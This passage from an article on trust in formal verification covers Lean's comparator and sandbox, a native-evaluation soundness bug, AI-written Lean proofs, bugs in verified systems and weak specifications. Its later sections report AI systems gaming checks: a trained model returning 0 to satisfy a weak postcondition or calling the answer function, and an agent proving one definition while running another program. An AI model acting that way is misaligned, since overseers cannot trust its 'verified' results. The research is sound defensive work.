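3. Repeat     Build and export the solution in the same way.
4. Compare    Check that the theorem, and every definition its
              statement uses, is the same in both.
5. Axioms     Check that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
6. Replay     Run the exported solution through Lean's kernel.
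```

The sandbox lets the build read files anywhere on the computer but write almost nowhere outside the project's build directory. Comparator exports the challenge before any of the solution's code runs. It also avoids loading Lean's compiled files, which go straight into a program's memory and could be used to attack it.

Step 4 protects the meaning of the theorem. An AI system might define `reverse` as a function that returns its input unchanged. The theorem would look the same and have a one-line proof, but comparator would reject it because the two definitions of `reverse` differ. Comparator would also reject altered notation, because it compares what the symbols stand for.

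Comparator is reliable only if the challenge file, everything that file imports and the project's build settings are trustworthy. The user must not have compiled the solution beforehand, because the solution's code could have replaced the theorem in the challenge with an easier one. The kernel must also be correct, although a user can add nanoda as a second checker, so that a false proof would have to get past both.

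The sandbox also has to work, and it depends on Linux. The proof checker's kernel could check the proof with a few thousand lines of code, but containing the author's program requires an operating system with tens of millions. The recommended command includes a setting that guards against a known weakness in the sandbox, which Linux 7.1 was due to fix. A cautious user can avoid relying on the sandbox by building the solution on a separate computer and copying over the result.

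Comparator is also unverified. Rute argued in May 2025 that any failure in a tool of this kind should be treated like a kernel bug, even if the kernel was not at fault. That seems right, because either fault can lead a user to accept a false theorem.

Some challenges also leave a definition for the solver to fill in, and comparator alone isn't enough to check these. Suppose a challenge asks whether a conjecture C is true. The solver is supposed to define A as either "true" or "false" and then prove that C holds exactly when A does. But a solver could define A as C itself, which makes the proof trivial. Comparator would accept it, even though the question is still open. Lean therefore requires a further check, possibly by a person, whenever a solution fills in a definition.

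The public Lean leaderboard for AI systems divides the work similarly. New problems get a careful review, while comparator checks the solutions automatically.

Rechecking has also become easier. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes `lake check`, a command introduced in Lean 4.35.0 that exports a whole project and rechecks it in a sandbox. With `--paranoid`, the command also runs nanoda, lean4lean and two new kernels. One of these, con-leche, is the first Lean kernel written in Lean to come with a proof of consistency. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, assuming that the set theory is consistent.

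This rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's checking algorithm, but not in the Lean compiler and runtime it depends on. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. A fault in one runtime is then unlikely to let a bad proof pass both versions. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, so the extra check takes little time. However, `lake check` rechecks whatever theorem the project contains, so someone who did not write the theorem still has to compare it with a trusted version.

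### When compiled code settles a step

Lean can prove some statements by calculation. The kernel normally does this by applying definitions, which is slow. With native evaluation, Lean compiles the calculation to machine code, runs it and accepts the answer as an axiom.

This adds the compiler to the trusted base, and a good deal of library code with it. For speed, a Lean library can attach a fast program to a function and use it in place of the logical definition whenever compiled code runs. Nobody has to prove that the two agree. In September 2026 Trail of Bits, a security company, described a string function for which they didn't. The function extracts part of a string, and the two versions gave different answers for a position far beyond the string's end:

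```
Extract one byte from "abc" at an enormous position

Logical definition      ""
Compiled code           "abc"
```

Ordinary evaluation proves that the result is empty, while native evaluation "proves" that it is "abc". Together they imply that an empty string equals a non-empty one. Trail of Bits used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and Lean's editor showed the blue check marks. The kernel had made no mistake, but the computer had run a different function from the one the logic described, as with the counter in Monniaux and Boulmé's example from CompCert.

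The company found the bug while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers merged a fix for the unsafe memory access about three hours after the report and removed the remaining disagreement between the two versions five days later.

A reader could have caught the false proof without knowing about the bug. For this theorem, `#print axioms` listed the three standard axioms and a fourth with `native_decide` in its name, which showed that the proof relied on compiled code for a step. Up to Lean 4.28.0, such proofs depended on the axiom `Lean.trustCompiler`, so a script that searched only for that name would have missed the new one. Allowing only a fixed list of axioms, as comparator does, is safer than searching for forbidden ones.

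The Lean Language Reference describes certain tactics that use native evaluation as generally trustworthy, because they add only a fixed set of code to the trusted base, and people have examined that code. Unrestricted use is much riskier, since the trusted base then includes every fast replacement in every imported library. An untrusted author could get a false theorem accepted without any bug in Lean, by supplying a library with a deliberately wrong replacement. lean4checker and comparator can't check proofs that use native evaluation, because they have no access to the compiler. A proof from an untrusted author should therefore avoid native evaluation.

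### Two proofs that are too long to read

In September 2026 Anthropic published a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that is about 13 million lines long. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days. People sometimes suggested priorities, but according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

The agents worked on Prove2Me, a platform that treats each theorem as a separate task. It checks a proof against the statements of the theorems it uses, without loading their proofs. This saves time but doesn't check the whole argument. For instance, separate checks alone would not rule out a circular argument, in which the proof of A uses B and the proof of B uses A.

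The team therefore recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform the next morning, and a day later built them as a single Lean project. The build was set to fail if the final theorem used any axiom beyond the standard three. It also derived Mathlib's version of Fermat's Last Theorem from the new one. The team then ran comparator with a reference file that imports only Mathlib, which replayed the entire proof through Lean's kernel. Nanoda, with small published changes to make it faster, also accepted the whole proof.

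Repeating these checks takes a powerful computer. Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project at Imperial College London to formalise the theorem, to look at the code. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), he recalls running it in a sandbox on his own computer, which soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A clean build takes almost six hours on a machine of that size. Buzzard's run was a useful second check, but one entirely independent of Anthropic would require a similar machine from another source.

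People had to read very little, because the final statement involves only positive whole numbers, addition, powers and inequality, all of which Lean and Mathlib already define. The proof introduces many difficult concepts, but the statement doesn't mention them, so a badly chosen definition could make the proof fail but could not weaken the final theorem. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample before anyone tried to prove it. If nobody had noticed, the agents would have wasted time on a lemma they could not prove.

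This applies only to the final theorem. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare parts of the code with the papers behind it. Some intermediate results covered only the special curves this proof needs, and others used definitions that differed from those in the papers. The comparison established no mathematical error, but anyone who wants to reuse an intermediate theorem has to read its statement and definitions first. Anthropic warns in its documentation that the code "has not been refereed as mathematics".

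The proof is also hard to keep up to date. Moving it from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, the release with five soundness fixes, meant changing 7,620 proof files, about a quarter of the total.

In October, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced an even longer proof, with 43.1 million lines. The company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite groups. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages, which few people could read either. Formalising it revealed 34 noteworthy places where the published arguments needed changes.

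Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that Lean's kernel checked every logical step. Their project page mentions neither comparator nor a second kernel. A bigger difference from the Fermat proof is that people have to read much more to understand the theorem. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on a certain list, which includes several infinite families and 26 exceptional groups, so the statement has to define them all. Most of the exceptional groups are not yet in Mathlib. On Xena, Buzzard counted about 5,600 lines of relevant definitions in an AI-generated library and wrote that he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the exceptional groups carefully.

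Buzzard thinks the proof by Axiom's system is the best evidence that the statement is right. It is good evidence that no faulty definition left a simple group off the list, because the theorem would then be false and a sound kernel would not accept a proof. But if a definition let in groups that don't belong, the theorem would still be true, only weaker than the one mathematicians know. In the extreme case, a family that included every finite simple group would make the theorem trivial. Comparator would not detect an overly broad definition either, because it relies on somebody having already checked the definitions in the challenge file.

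## Bugs found where verified code meets unverified code

A verified program has to read files, send messages and run on a computer, usually with the help of code that nobody has verified, so it can go wrong in ways that a mathematical theorem with a checked statement and proof cannot. Three studies have looked for bugs in finished verified software, and nearly all the bugs they found were in unverified code or in the specifications and tools that the proofs relied on.

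### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that exchange messages, some of which get lost or arrive twice. The protocols that keep the computers in agreement are hard to implement. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems whose developers had proved their implementations correct. IronFleet and Verdi keep identical copies of a service on several servers, so that the service keeps running if one server crashes. Chapar stores data on several servers and guarantees that nobody sees an effect without its cause, such as a reply without the request it answers.

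Fonseca and colleagues read the code, wrote tests and used a fuzzer, a program that feeds software large numbers of unusual inputs or conditions to see what breaks. Theirs duplicated and reordered network packets and made disk operations fail. Whenever they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others. They found 16 in all:

| Where | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
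| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success when the prover had crashed |
| Shim layer | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one |

The shim layer connects the verified program to the operating system. It had eight bugs in Verdi, three in Chapar and none in IronFleet, which has the fewest unverified components. Nine of these 11 bugs made servers crash or hang.

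One of Chapar's bugs shows how a valid proof can fail to protect a user. The proof assumed a reliable network, but the shim layer sent updates by UDP, a simple protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. That made this sequence possible:

```
Client A    writes "NA", then replaces it with "Request"
Client B    reads "Request" and writes "Reply"
Network     delivers A's first update a second time
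Client C    reads "Reply", then looks for the request and reads "NA"
```

Client C sees the reply without the request, which is what Chapar was designed to prevent.

In Verdi, even a function extracted from verified code could crash. It called itself once for each request that another server had missed, and ran out of stack memory when that server was more than 500,000 requests behind. The function was correct, but the proof did not cover how much memory it needed.

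The most alarming bug was in IronFleet's build tool. The developers had packaged a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover couldn't start. The build tool read a line reporting zero errors and stopped before the line reporting that the prover had failed. It therefore accepted any program, including one that asserted "false", and built an executable from it. As in the DeepSeek case, the proof never reached the program meant to check it.

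Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated the gap in IronFleet's specification by changing seven lines of code so that a server no longer ignored repeated requests. The changed program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap and did not consider it a bug because, as they understood it, the property they set out to prove did not require servers to ignore repeated requests. They added a comment to the source code to clarify this.

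Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the verified systems' protocols, despite spending more than eight months looking specifically for them. They counted 12 protocol bugs in a sample of one year's bug reports for four widely used unverified systems. They warn against comparing the totals directly, because the unverified systems have many more features and users.

### A 156-byte file that broke Lean's runtime

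Kim Morrison, one of Lean's core developers, used Claude Code to create lean-zip, a library for formats such as gzip and ZIP. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (CC, 2026) reports that the work took about 660 sessions between February and April 2026. AI agents wrote the code and proved that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. The theorem does not cover files compressed by other programs.

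In April, Kiran Gopinathan had a Claude agent look for bugs in lean-zip, as he describes in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. He first removed the theorems and documentation, in case an agent that knew about the proofs gave up early. He also removed the links to the original C library, so that only the Lean code remained. The agent ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours, while other tools checked for invalid uses of memory. It also wrote 48 files modelled on known attacks against compression software.

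After 105,823,818 runs, the agent had found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. It had found one in Lean's runtime, in the function that allocates arrays. An array of n bytes needs a 24-byte header, so the runtime asks for 24 + n bytes. It does this sum with 64-bit numbers, which start again from 0 after 2^64 − 1:

```
Requested length n     2^64 − 1
24 + n                 2^64 + 23
Result in 64 bits      23
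```

The runtime therefore obtained 23 bytes, too few even for the header. It then tried to read up to 2^64 − 1 bytes from a file into the array, writing past the end of the memory it had allocated. An attacker could cause this with a 156-byte ZIP file, because a ZIP file records the length of its compressed data and lean-zip passed that number to the runtime without checking it. Every version of Lean 4 up to that time had the bug, which also affected programs unrelated to compression.

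The second bug was in lean-zip's archive parser, which reads ZIP file headers and has no theorems proved about it. If a header gave a length of several exabytes, the parser tried to allocate that much memory and crashed. An attacker could use such a file to shut down a service. The ordinary `unzip` program first compares the stated length with the file's size. The same check in lean-zip would have blocked both attacks, though the runtime bug would still have put other Lean programs at risk.

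The proofs only partly explain why lean-zip's own code has no memory errors. Ordinary Lean code does not handle memory addresses directly, so it would have few such errors even without proofs. The archive parser had no memory errors of its own either.

### The dispute over libcrux

libcrux is a cryptographic library written in Rust by the company Cryspen, which transferred its cryptographic engineering to a new company, CE Labs, in June 2026 (Cryspen's *Announcing CE Labs* (2026)). The developers have proved parts of it correct with F*, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The library includes ML-KEM, a method for establishing a secret key, and ML-DSA, a method for signing data, both designed to resist quantum computers.

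In November 2025, Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux generated different keys and signatures from the same starting data on two ARM computers. The cause was unverified code that stood in for a missing processor instruction. In February 2026, *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography*, by the cryptographic software auditing company Symbolic Software, reported further bugs in libcrux and related libraries. The most serious was in the hpke-rs library, where unverified code counted encrypted messages with a 32-bit number, which returns to 0 after about 4.3 billion messages. Each message's encryption uses a value derived from this count, and if the value repeats, an attacker may be able to read or forge messages.

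Cryspen's Karthikeyan Bhargavan replied a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). He wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" and that bugs in verified libraries had repeatedly turned up in wrappers and platform-specific code. He also acknowledged that not all of libcrux's code was verified yet, and said Cryspen was making its documentation more precise.

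Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) responded with two errors in the formal specification of ML-KEM and one false lemma. The first error concerns rounding. ML-KEM compresses numbers to d bits and later expands them by multiplying by 3329 and dividing by 2^d. To round a division to the nearest whole number, one can add half the divisor first and then round down:

```
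Correct           (3329·x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d
Specification     (3329·x + 1664) / 2^d
```

Compressing divides by 3329, so it correctly adds 1664, which is half of 3329 rounded down. The specification mistakenly added 1664 when expanding too. For x = 0 and d = 1, it gives 832 instead of 0.

The program that people ran used the correct formula, but the definition it was supposed to match was wrong. A real attempt to prove that they matched should have failed and exposed the mistake. That didn't happen because the build accepted the proof for this part without checking it. Contrary to this, Symbolic Software argued that even complete proofs would only have shown the code to be correct against a wrong definition.

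The false lemma, which claimed that certain 12-bit numbers always fit in a single bit, went undetected for a similar reason. The build skips slow proofs by default, including this one, and Symbolic Software found no script in the project that turned them back on. Cryspen's status file nevertheless marked the module as fully verified.

Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs' libcrux* (2026) reports a later error, in which the F* description of a multiplication instruction computed x times x instead of x times y. A full check could have missed this error because the developers had stated the properties of the multiplication as axioms, which F* accepts without proof, and had hidden the faulty definition from the solver. Real processors multiply correctly, so again the running program was unaffected.

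The same post described two errors that did affect it, both in unverified code for checking ML-DSA signatures. In one, a programmer had doubled one of the numbers used to calculate the upper limit for values in a signature. For the smallest version of ML-DSA, the limit should have been 130,994, but the code used 262,066. No value it read could exceed 131,072, so the check never rejected anything. The developers fixed both errors on 4 March and credited the discoverer.

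*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), Symbolic Software's paper on the case, counts 13 vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. "Vulnerability" is a strong word for those four, since none of them made libcrux calculate a wrong result. Bhargavan's claim holds if "verified code" means running code whose proofs somebody has checked, but not if it means everything that Cryspen's status file listed as verified, and users had little besides that file to go by.

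The two companies also disagree about how the bugs were disclosed. Symbolic Software says Cryspen closed its proposed fixes, blocked its account and then applied the fixes without credit. It also says Cryspen called the disclosures irresponsible. A security advisory reproduced by GCVE does credit Nadim Kobeissi with first reporting two of the bugs.

### Could the pattern come from where people looked?

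A search can only find bugs in the places it covers and of the kinds its methods detect. Fonseca and colleagues did not study the operating system, the core of each prover or the hardware, and they acknowledge that they may have missed bugs there. Their results are weak evidence that the shim layer is worse than the rest of the trusted base. The results are better evidence about the protocols, which the researchers searched for months without finding a bug.

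Fuzzing also finds some kinds of error more easily than others. Crashes are easy to find because nobody needs to know the right answer to recognise one. Gopinathan's tools would have detected a crash or an invalid memory access, but not a decompressor that quietly returned the wrong data. Finding wrong answers requires something to compare them with, as Yang and colleagues had when they tested CompCert against other compilers. Fuzzing libcrux would not have revealed the mistakes in its ML-KEM specification, because the program was right and somebody had to read the specification to find them. Errors that fuzzing tends to miss are probably more common than the counts suggest.

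Bug reports from ordinary users depend less on a researcher's choices. Bhargavan gives figures for HACL*, an older verified library that Firefox and Linux use. Its developers generate about 135,000 lines of C and assembly from verified source code, and the library also includes 1,800 lines of unverified C. If bugs were spread evenly, about one in 75 would be in the unverified C. But over nine years, Bhargavan reports, the developers found errors in the specifications twice, and users found bugs in the unverified C more often than that. Bhargavan helped write HACL*, and faults that appear only on certain platforms are easy to notice, but neither fact seems enough to explain so large a difference.

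Good test results alone don't show that proofs are the reason for them. libcrux passes Crucible, Symbolic Software's set of tests for ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Symbolic Software (2026) reports that several implementations it does not class as formally verified also pass, and that developers had already fixed most of the bugs the tests were designed to catch.

### Testing the boundary

Fonseca and colleagues turned their methods into a toolkit called PK. It connects small test programs directly to the shim layer, leaving out the verified code, so that all the testing effort goes into the part that the proofs don't cover. It then makes the network and disk misbehave. PK detects 13 of the 16 bugs. One of the three it misses is the stack overflow in Verdi. The team already knew about the 16 bugs when they built PK, so it may do worse on new ones.

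PK also tests the verification tools by giving them programs that should fail verification. A similar test of libcrux's build, with a deliberately false lemma in each module, would have shown which proofs the build was skipping.

To check specifications, PK makes random changes to the program and reruns the verifier. If a program with a feature disabled still passes, the specification probably doesn't require that feature. A developer then has to decide whether the missing requirement matters. For example, IronFleet still passes if it stops ignoring repeated requests. PK needed between 18 and 8,015 attempts on average to rediscover this, depending on the function.

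### Stating the boundary and making it smaller

Users can test the unverified parts only if they know which parts those are. For one libcrux module, the status file listed the code as fully verified, a comment in the source code gave a lower level of verification, and the build settings skipped the proofs. Developers could avoid such contradictions by generating the status file from the build. Kobeissi compared libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptographic library and found the same types of failure in both. The developers differed in how they managed these failures, including whether they ran the proofs automatically and explained clearly what the proofs covered.

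*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind project in which AI agents proved security properties of the Signal messenger's library at the level of machine code. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and rely on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor descriptions. A sceptical reader can concentrate on the proof checker and those 26,000 lines, which are 0.4% of the length of the proofs.

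Developers can also remove components from the trusted base. SampCert, a project led by Jean-Baptiste Tristan, produces random noise for differential privacy, a method of publishing statistics that reveal little about any one person. Attackers have broken such systems by exploiting rounding errors in ordinary computer arithmetic, so the noise must follow the intended distribution exactly. Tristan's team proved that SampCert's noise does, in more than 12,000 lines of Lean.

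SampCert's developers then wrote their own extractor to turn the verified functions into code for release. According to the June slides from Lean, the released code never goes through Lean's compiler, so the trusted base contains the extractor instead of the compiler. Amazon uses SampCert in a service for analysing shared data, and for one type of noise SampCert is more than twice as fast as a comparable library.

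A custom extractor can be much simpler than a general compiler if it only has to handle the features that one project uses. But far fewer people use it than a popular compiler, so an error in it may go unnoticed for longer. Monniaux and Boulmé described the same trade-off for CompCert. People still have to trust whatever compiles and runs the extracted code.

Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental cryptography library announced in November, does not use a compiler for its algorithms. Language models wrote each algorithm in assembly language for six types of processor. Lean proofs show that the assembly computes the specified function and that its running time does not reveal secrets. The timing property is hard to guarantee for a library like libcrux, because a compiler can turn code that always takes the same time into code whose running time varies.

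But applications still need other code to call the algorithms. Verified Garbage's developers wrote a component that connects their library to rustls, a popular program for secure internet connections. Cryspen had written one too, which rejected about 75% of valid signatures of one common type, according to Symbolic Software's *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026). Each signature contains two numbers, and the standard format adds an extra zero byte to a number whose first bit is 1. Cryspen's component accepted only numbers without the extra byte, so it accepted a signature only when both numbers had a first bit of 0, which happens a quarter of the time. A test with a handful of valid signatures would almost certainly have exposed the error.

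## Whether the specification says what was wanted

A compiler proof relates two programs, and seL4's proofs relate C code to more abstract descriptions of it. A computer can check these proofs because the things they relate are formal objects. But a specification also has to match what somebody wanted, which is not a formal object, so no proof can show that it does. Writing the intention down more precisely only produces another specification, which may also be wrong.

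### Sorting a list

Suppose that somebody wants a program to sort a list of whole numbers, and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. This program satisfies the specification:

```
sort(xs) = []
```

An empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order, so the proof is trivial. The usual repair is to require also that the output be a rearrangement of the input, meaning that each number appears equally often in both. For the input [3, 1, 2, 1], some possible outputs compare as follows:

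| Output | In order? | Rearrangement of the input? |
|---|---|---|
| [] | Yes | No |
| [3, 1, 2, 1] | No | Yes |
| [1, 2, 3] | Yes | No, because a 1 is missing |
| [1, 1, 2, 3] | Yes | Yes |

A specification that required the same numbers in both lists, without counting how often each one appears, would have accepted [1, 2, 3]. With the correct definition, every list of whole numbers has exactly one acceptable output.

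This is no longer true if the program sorts records, such as people by age. Somebody who has already sorted the list by name may expect people of the same age to stay in alphabetical order, but the specification allows any order among them.

### Compressing a file

lean-zip's main theorem, that decompressing compressed data returns the original, has a similar gap. It would still be true if both functions returned their input unchanged, but the program would compress nothing.

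According to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, lean-zip's proofs also cover DEFLATE, the compression method ZIP files normally use. They cover Huffman coding, which gives common symbols shorter codes, and CRC32, a checksum for detecting damaged data. A program that only copied its input would have no Huffman codes to prove anything about. But even a program that follows the DEFLATE standard exactly may compress nothing, because the standard allows uncompressed blocks.

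Requiring the output to be shorter than the input would not work either. There are 2^n different files of n bits and only 2^n − 1 shorter ones, so at least two files would have the same compressed form, and no program could restore both. The practical way to judge compression is to measure it on typical files.

A proof can establish that a decompressor handles files from other programs only if somebody has first defined the file format formally. Senjak (2018) did this for DEFLATE in Coq and tested the definition. He also proved that a compression algorithm was the inverse of decompression.

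ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a decompressor for a newer format, Zstandard. One of its functions builds a table of states from symbol probabilities, and the standard provides three sample tables for testing it. Language models took about 20 minutes to prove four properties of every table the function can return, such as that each symbol has the right number of states. But swapping two different rows of a correct table would preserve all four properties and make the program misread real files. The sample tables would expose that mistake, so they remain useful after the proof.

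### Mistakes that make a proof fail, and mistakes that don't

Specifications usually have a precondition, which describes the inputs a program must handle, and a postcondition, which describes acceptable outputs. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates four kinds of mistake with a program that searches a sorted list. The program should return the first position of a given number, or −1 if the number is absent.

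| Mistake | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The precondition excludes valid inputs | Each number must be larger than the one before | The proof does not cover lists with repeated numbers |
| The precondition allows invalid inputs | The list need not be sorted | A correct program may fail verification |
| The postcondition accepts wrong outputs | Any position of the number will do | A wrong program may pass |
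| The postcondition rejects correct outputs | −1 is not allowed | A correct program fails verification |

Somebody will probably notice the mistakes that make a correct program fail. The other two are more dangerous because the proof succeeds.

Preconditions that contradict each other exclude every input, so any program meets the specification. When the requirements for the output contradict each other, no program can meet them. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports such a conflict in its benchmark of 43 software repositories. One specification required a function to accept the character "=" as padding, and another required the function to reject it. Human reviewers had missed the conflict, but GPT-5.5 proved that no program could satisfy both specifications.

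A specification can also be wrong because of a definition it uses, as with the rounding formula in libcrux. Ye and colleagues found 38 faulty specifications while developing their benchmark. In 18, somebody had mistranslated a definition or its meaning from the original software. Another 17 lacked a necessary condition. For example, three required the result of combining two sequences of bits to be as long as the first, which it isn't if the second is shorter.

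Some specifications leave out a whole kind of requirement, such as running time. One repository in *Vero* contains a program that assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. The original uses an efficient but complicated method. Three of the four AI agents instead wrote programs that try every possible assignment, and these satisfied all 19 specifications. With 20 workers, such a program would compare about 2.4 × 10^18 assignments.

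Specifications also often omit secrecy. A password checker that stops at the first wrong character gives the right answer, but its running time reveals how many characters before that one were correct. A secrecy requirement has to compare two runs with different secrets and rule out any difference an outsider could observe.

### How well AI writes specifications and proofs

Two benchmarks from 2025, VERINA and CLEVER, tested whether AI could turn an English description into a specification, a program and a proof in Lean. The best systems in CLEVER's original evaluation completed one of its 161 problems.

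The vericoding benchmark, also from 2025, supplied the specifications. The 2026 thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* lists the best single-model results as 67.5% of tasks in Dafny, 30.9% in Verus (a verifier for Rust programs), and 17.9% in Lean. Of the tasks taken from VERINA, the best model solved 15.3% in Lean.

AI systems can now write nearly all such proofs for small programs. But VeriContest, a May 2026 benchmark of programming-contest problems in Rust, reports that GPT-5.5 wrote a correct program for 92% of problems on the first attempt and an adequate specification for 48%. When given both the program and the specification, it wrote an acceptable proof for 14%. It did all three tasks for only 5%.

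*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems for the benchmark's 1,007 problems in about 35 hours, at a cost of $1,792. This result is not directly comparable with GPT-5.5's, because GPT-5.5 had one attempt at each proof in Verus, while Opus 5.5 worked in Lean and could submit each proof up to 40 times. Still, Lean accepted 71% of the proofs at the first submission. Serbanuta and colleagues, who built the tool that translates the problems into Lean, also gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task for the 50 problems with the longest proofs, and it solved 49 of them.

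Larger programs are harder to verify. The best agent that Ye and colleagues tested, GPT-5.5 at a high effort setting, proved 87% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 repositories within the 90-minute limit.

Writing the specification can be harder than writing the program. Agarwal and colleagues asked models to write specifications for 581 problems from the contest site Codeforces. Gemini 3.1 Pro's specifications passed every test for 77.8% of the problems, and two other leading models managed 51% and 58%. For 187 problems where GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification, the researchers asked it for an ordinary Python program instead, and it solved 153. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones would probably do better.

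### Getting accepted without doing the job

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier method for generating verified programs, using Claude Opus 4.7. On a standard set of small programming problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those accepted had no postcondition. Dafny had checked other things about them, such as whether they stop, but not whether they gave the right answers, so "99% verified" would be a very misleading summary. The model was probably copying the format of the example in its prompt, so the missing postconditions are not evidence of cheating.

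In Vempaty and colleagues' system, one AI agent writes a specification and another writes a program that should meet it. In an early audit, about 27% of the program parts that Dafny had accepted made no reference to that specification. Some may have had adequate postconditions of their own, but in one case the agent had proved only that the result was not negative, and the program was wrong. The system now rejects parts that do not refer to the specification, but 11% to 15% of its fully verified Rust programs still fail hidden tests. Weak specifications are a likely cause, although errors in translation or in the tests could also contribute.

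Training can reward this behaviour. The thesis describes a small model that learned to write Dafny programs by reinforcement learning. It received the full reward for any program that Dafny accepted, and its average reward on new tasks rose from 0.02 to 0.58. For one task, the postcondition required only a non-negative result, and the model learned to return 0. In another, the specification included a function that calculated the answer, and the model called it. These examples come from an inspection of five tasks, so they don't show how common the behaviour was. After a filter removed tasks with poor specifications and very easy ones, a new training run reached only 0.25.

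The model exploited specifications that were already weak. Training gave it no incentive to change them, because the reward for doing so was zero. *SpecRL* (2026), which trains models to write specifications, likewise gives no reward for trivial specifications or added assumptions. Otherwise, a trivial specification that passes would receive a higher reward than a meaningful one that fails.

The agents in *Vero* could not benefit from weakening a specification either, because the grader copied only their code and proofs into a fresh version of the repository. The grader did reject 368 results whose proofs used disallowed axioms, mostly because of native evaluation. In the example Ye and colleagues give, the statement was true, so the agent had taken a shortcut rather than proved something false.

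In a more worrying submission from an earlier stage of the project, the proof was about one definition, but the computer ran a different program. That program gave the same answers as the definition in 20,440 tests, so testing alone would not have revealed the substitution. The grader now rejects this technique.

### Testing a specification on examples

A specification for sorting should accept [1, 1, 2, 3] as the output for [3, 1, 2, 1] and reject []. Agarwal and colleagues automated this test by turning specifications into programs that accept or reject an example. Their examples came from Codeforces and included inputs that contestants had devised to break one another's programs. When tested only on valid inputs and correct outputs, GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications passed on 76.6% of problems. Adding invalid inputs and wrong outputs lowered this to 57.8%.

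Vempaty and colleagues applied similar tests to the specifications of 1,316 programs that had complete proofs and passed ordinary tests. Only 535 of the specifications (41%) passed. The other programs may well be correct, but their proofs are weaker evidence of this than they seem.

Some researchers test specifications using whole programs as examples. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) presents a benchmark of 1,403 correct and incorrect programs, based on solutions submitted to contests. A good specification should let a verifier accept the correct programs and reject the others. A specification is too weak if a program could meet it and still fail a known test. *SWE-Proof* (2026) describes an agent that checks for this weakness in specifications for repairs to real software.

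Some specifications can't be tested by running them. Serbanuta and colleagues had to restate VeriContest's 1,007 specifications for their tool, and the benchmark's tests could confirm only 658 of them. An AI agent reviewed the rest, checking only a sample in some groups, and found no errors.

A model's review of a specification is weaker evidence than a test. When Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge 191 of its own faulty specifications, it approved 49. A model that misunderstands a task may repeat the mistake in the examples it writes, so at least some examples should come from the user, a published standard or existing tests.

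### Changing the program

Another check is to break the program deliberately and rerun the verifier, as Fonseca and colleagues' PK toolkit does. For example, a sorting program changed to return an empty list should no longer pass.

*ProofPulse* (Silva, 2026) describes a related tool for Dafny that identifies which parts of a program and its specification the proof uses. In an evaluation on 252 programs, the tool was particularly good at detecting unnecessary preconditions and proofs that establish nothing. Silva acknowledges that it cannot fully capture what the programmer meant.

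In Lean, a proof written for one program will often fail for another, even if both meet the specification. So when a proof fails after the program is changed, somebody has to look for a new proof before concluding that the specification rules out the changed program. The specification may also be strict but wrong. If it requires descending order and the user wanted ascending order, every change that affects the order will fail, and the check will not reveal the mistake.

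### Showing that the requirements can be met

Proving that at least one input satisfies all of a specification's assumptions shows that they don't contradict each other. A typical input is better than a trivial one, such as an empty list, because a trivial input may satisfy assumptions that exclude every useful case. Similarly, proving that at least one program meets all the requirements shows that they don't contradict each other.

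Ye and colleagues also let AI agents try to prove that the original program violated a specification, or that no program could satisfy it. The agents found the 38 faulty specifications this way. Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 and OpenAI's Codex found 30, with 25 in common, so Codex added only five to those Claude found.

Trying to prove intermediate claims can expose mistakes too. *Hardening Linux's C Code* (Klaus, 2026) reports that an AI prover found a counterexample to a lemma that had looked obviously true. But neither method will reveal that a specification is too weak, because there is nothing false to refute.

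### Comparing two specifications

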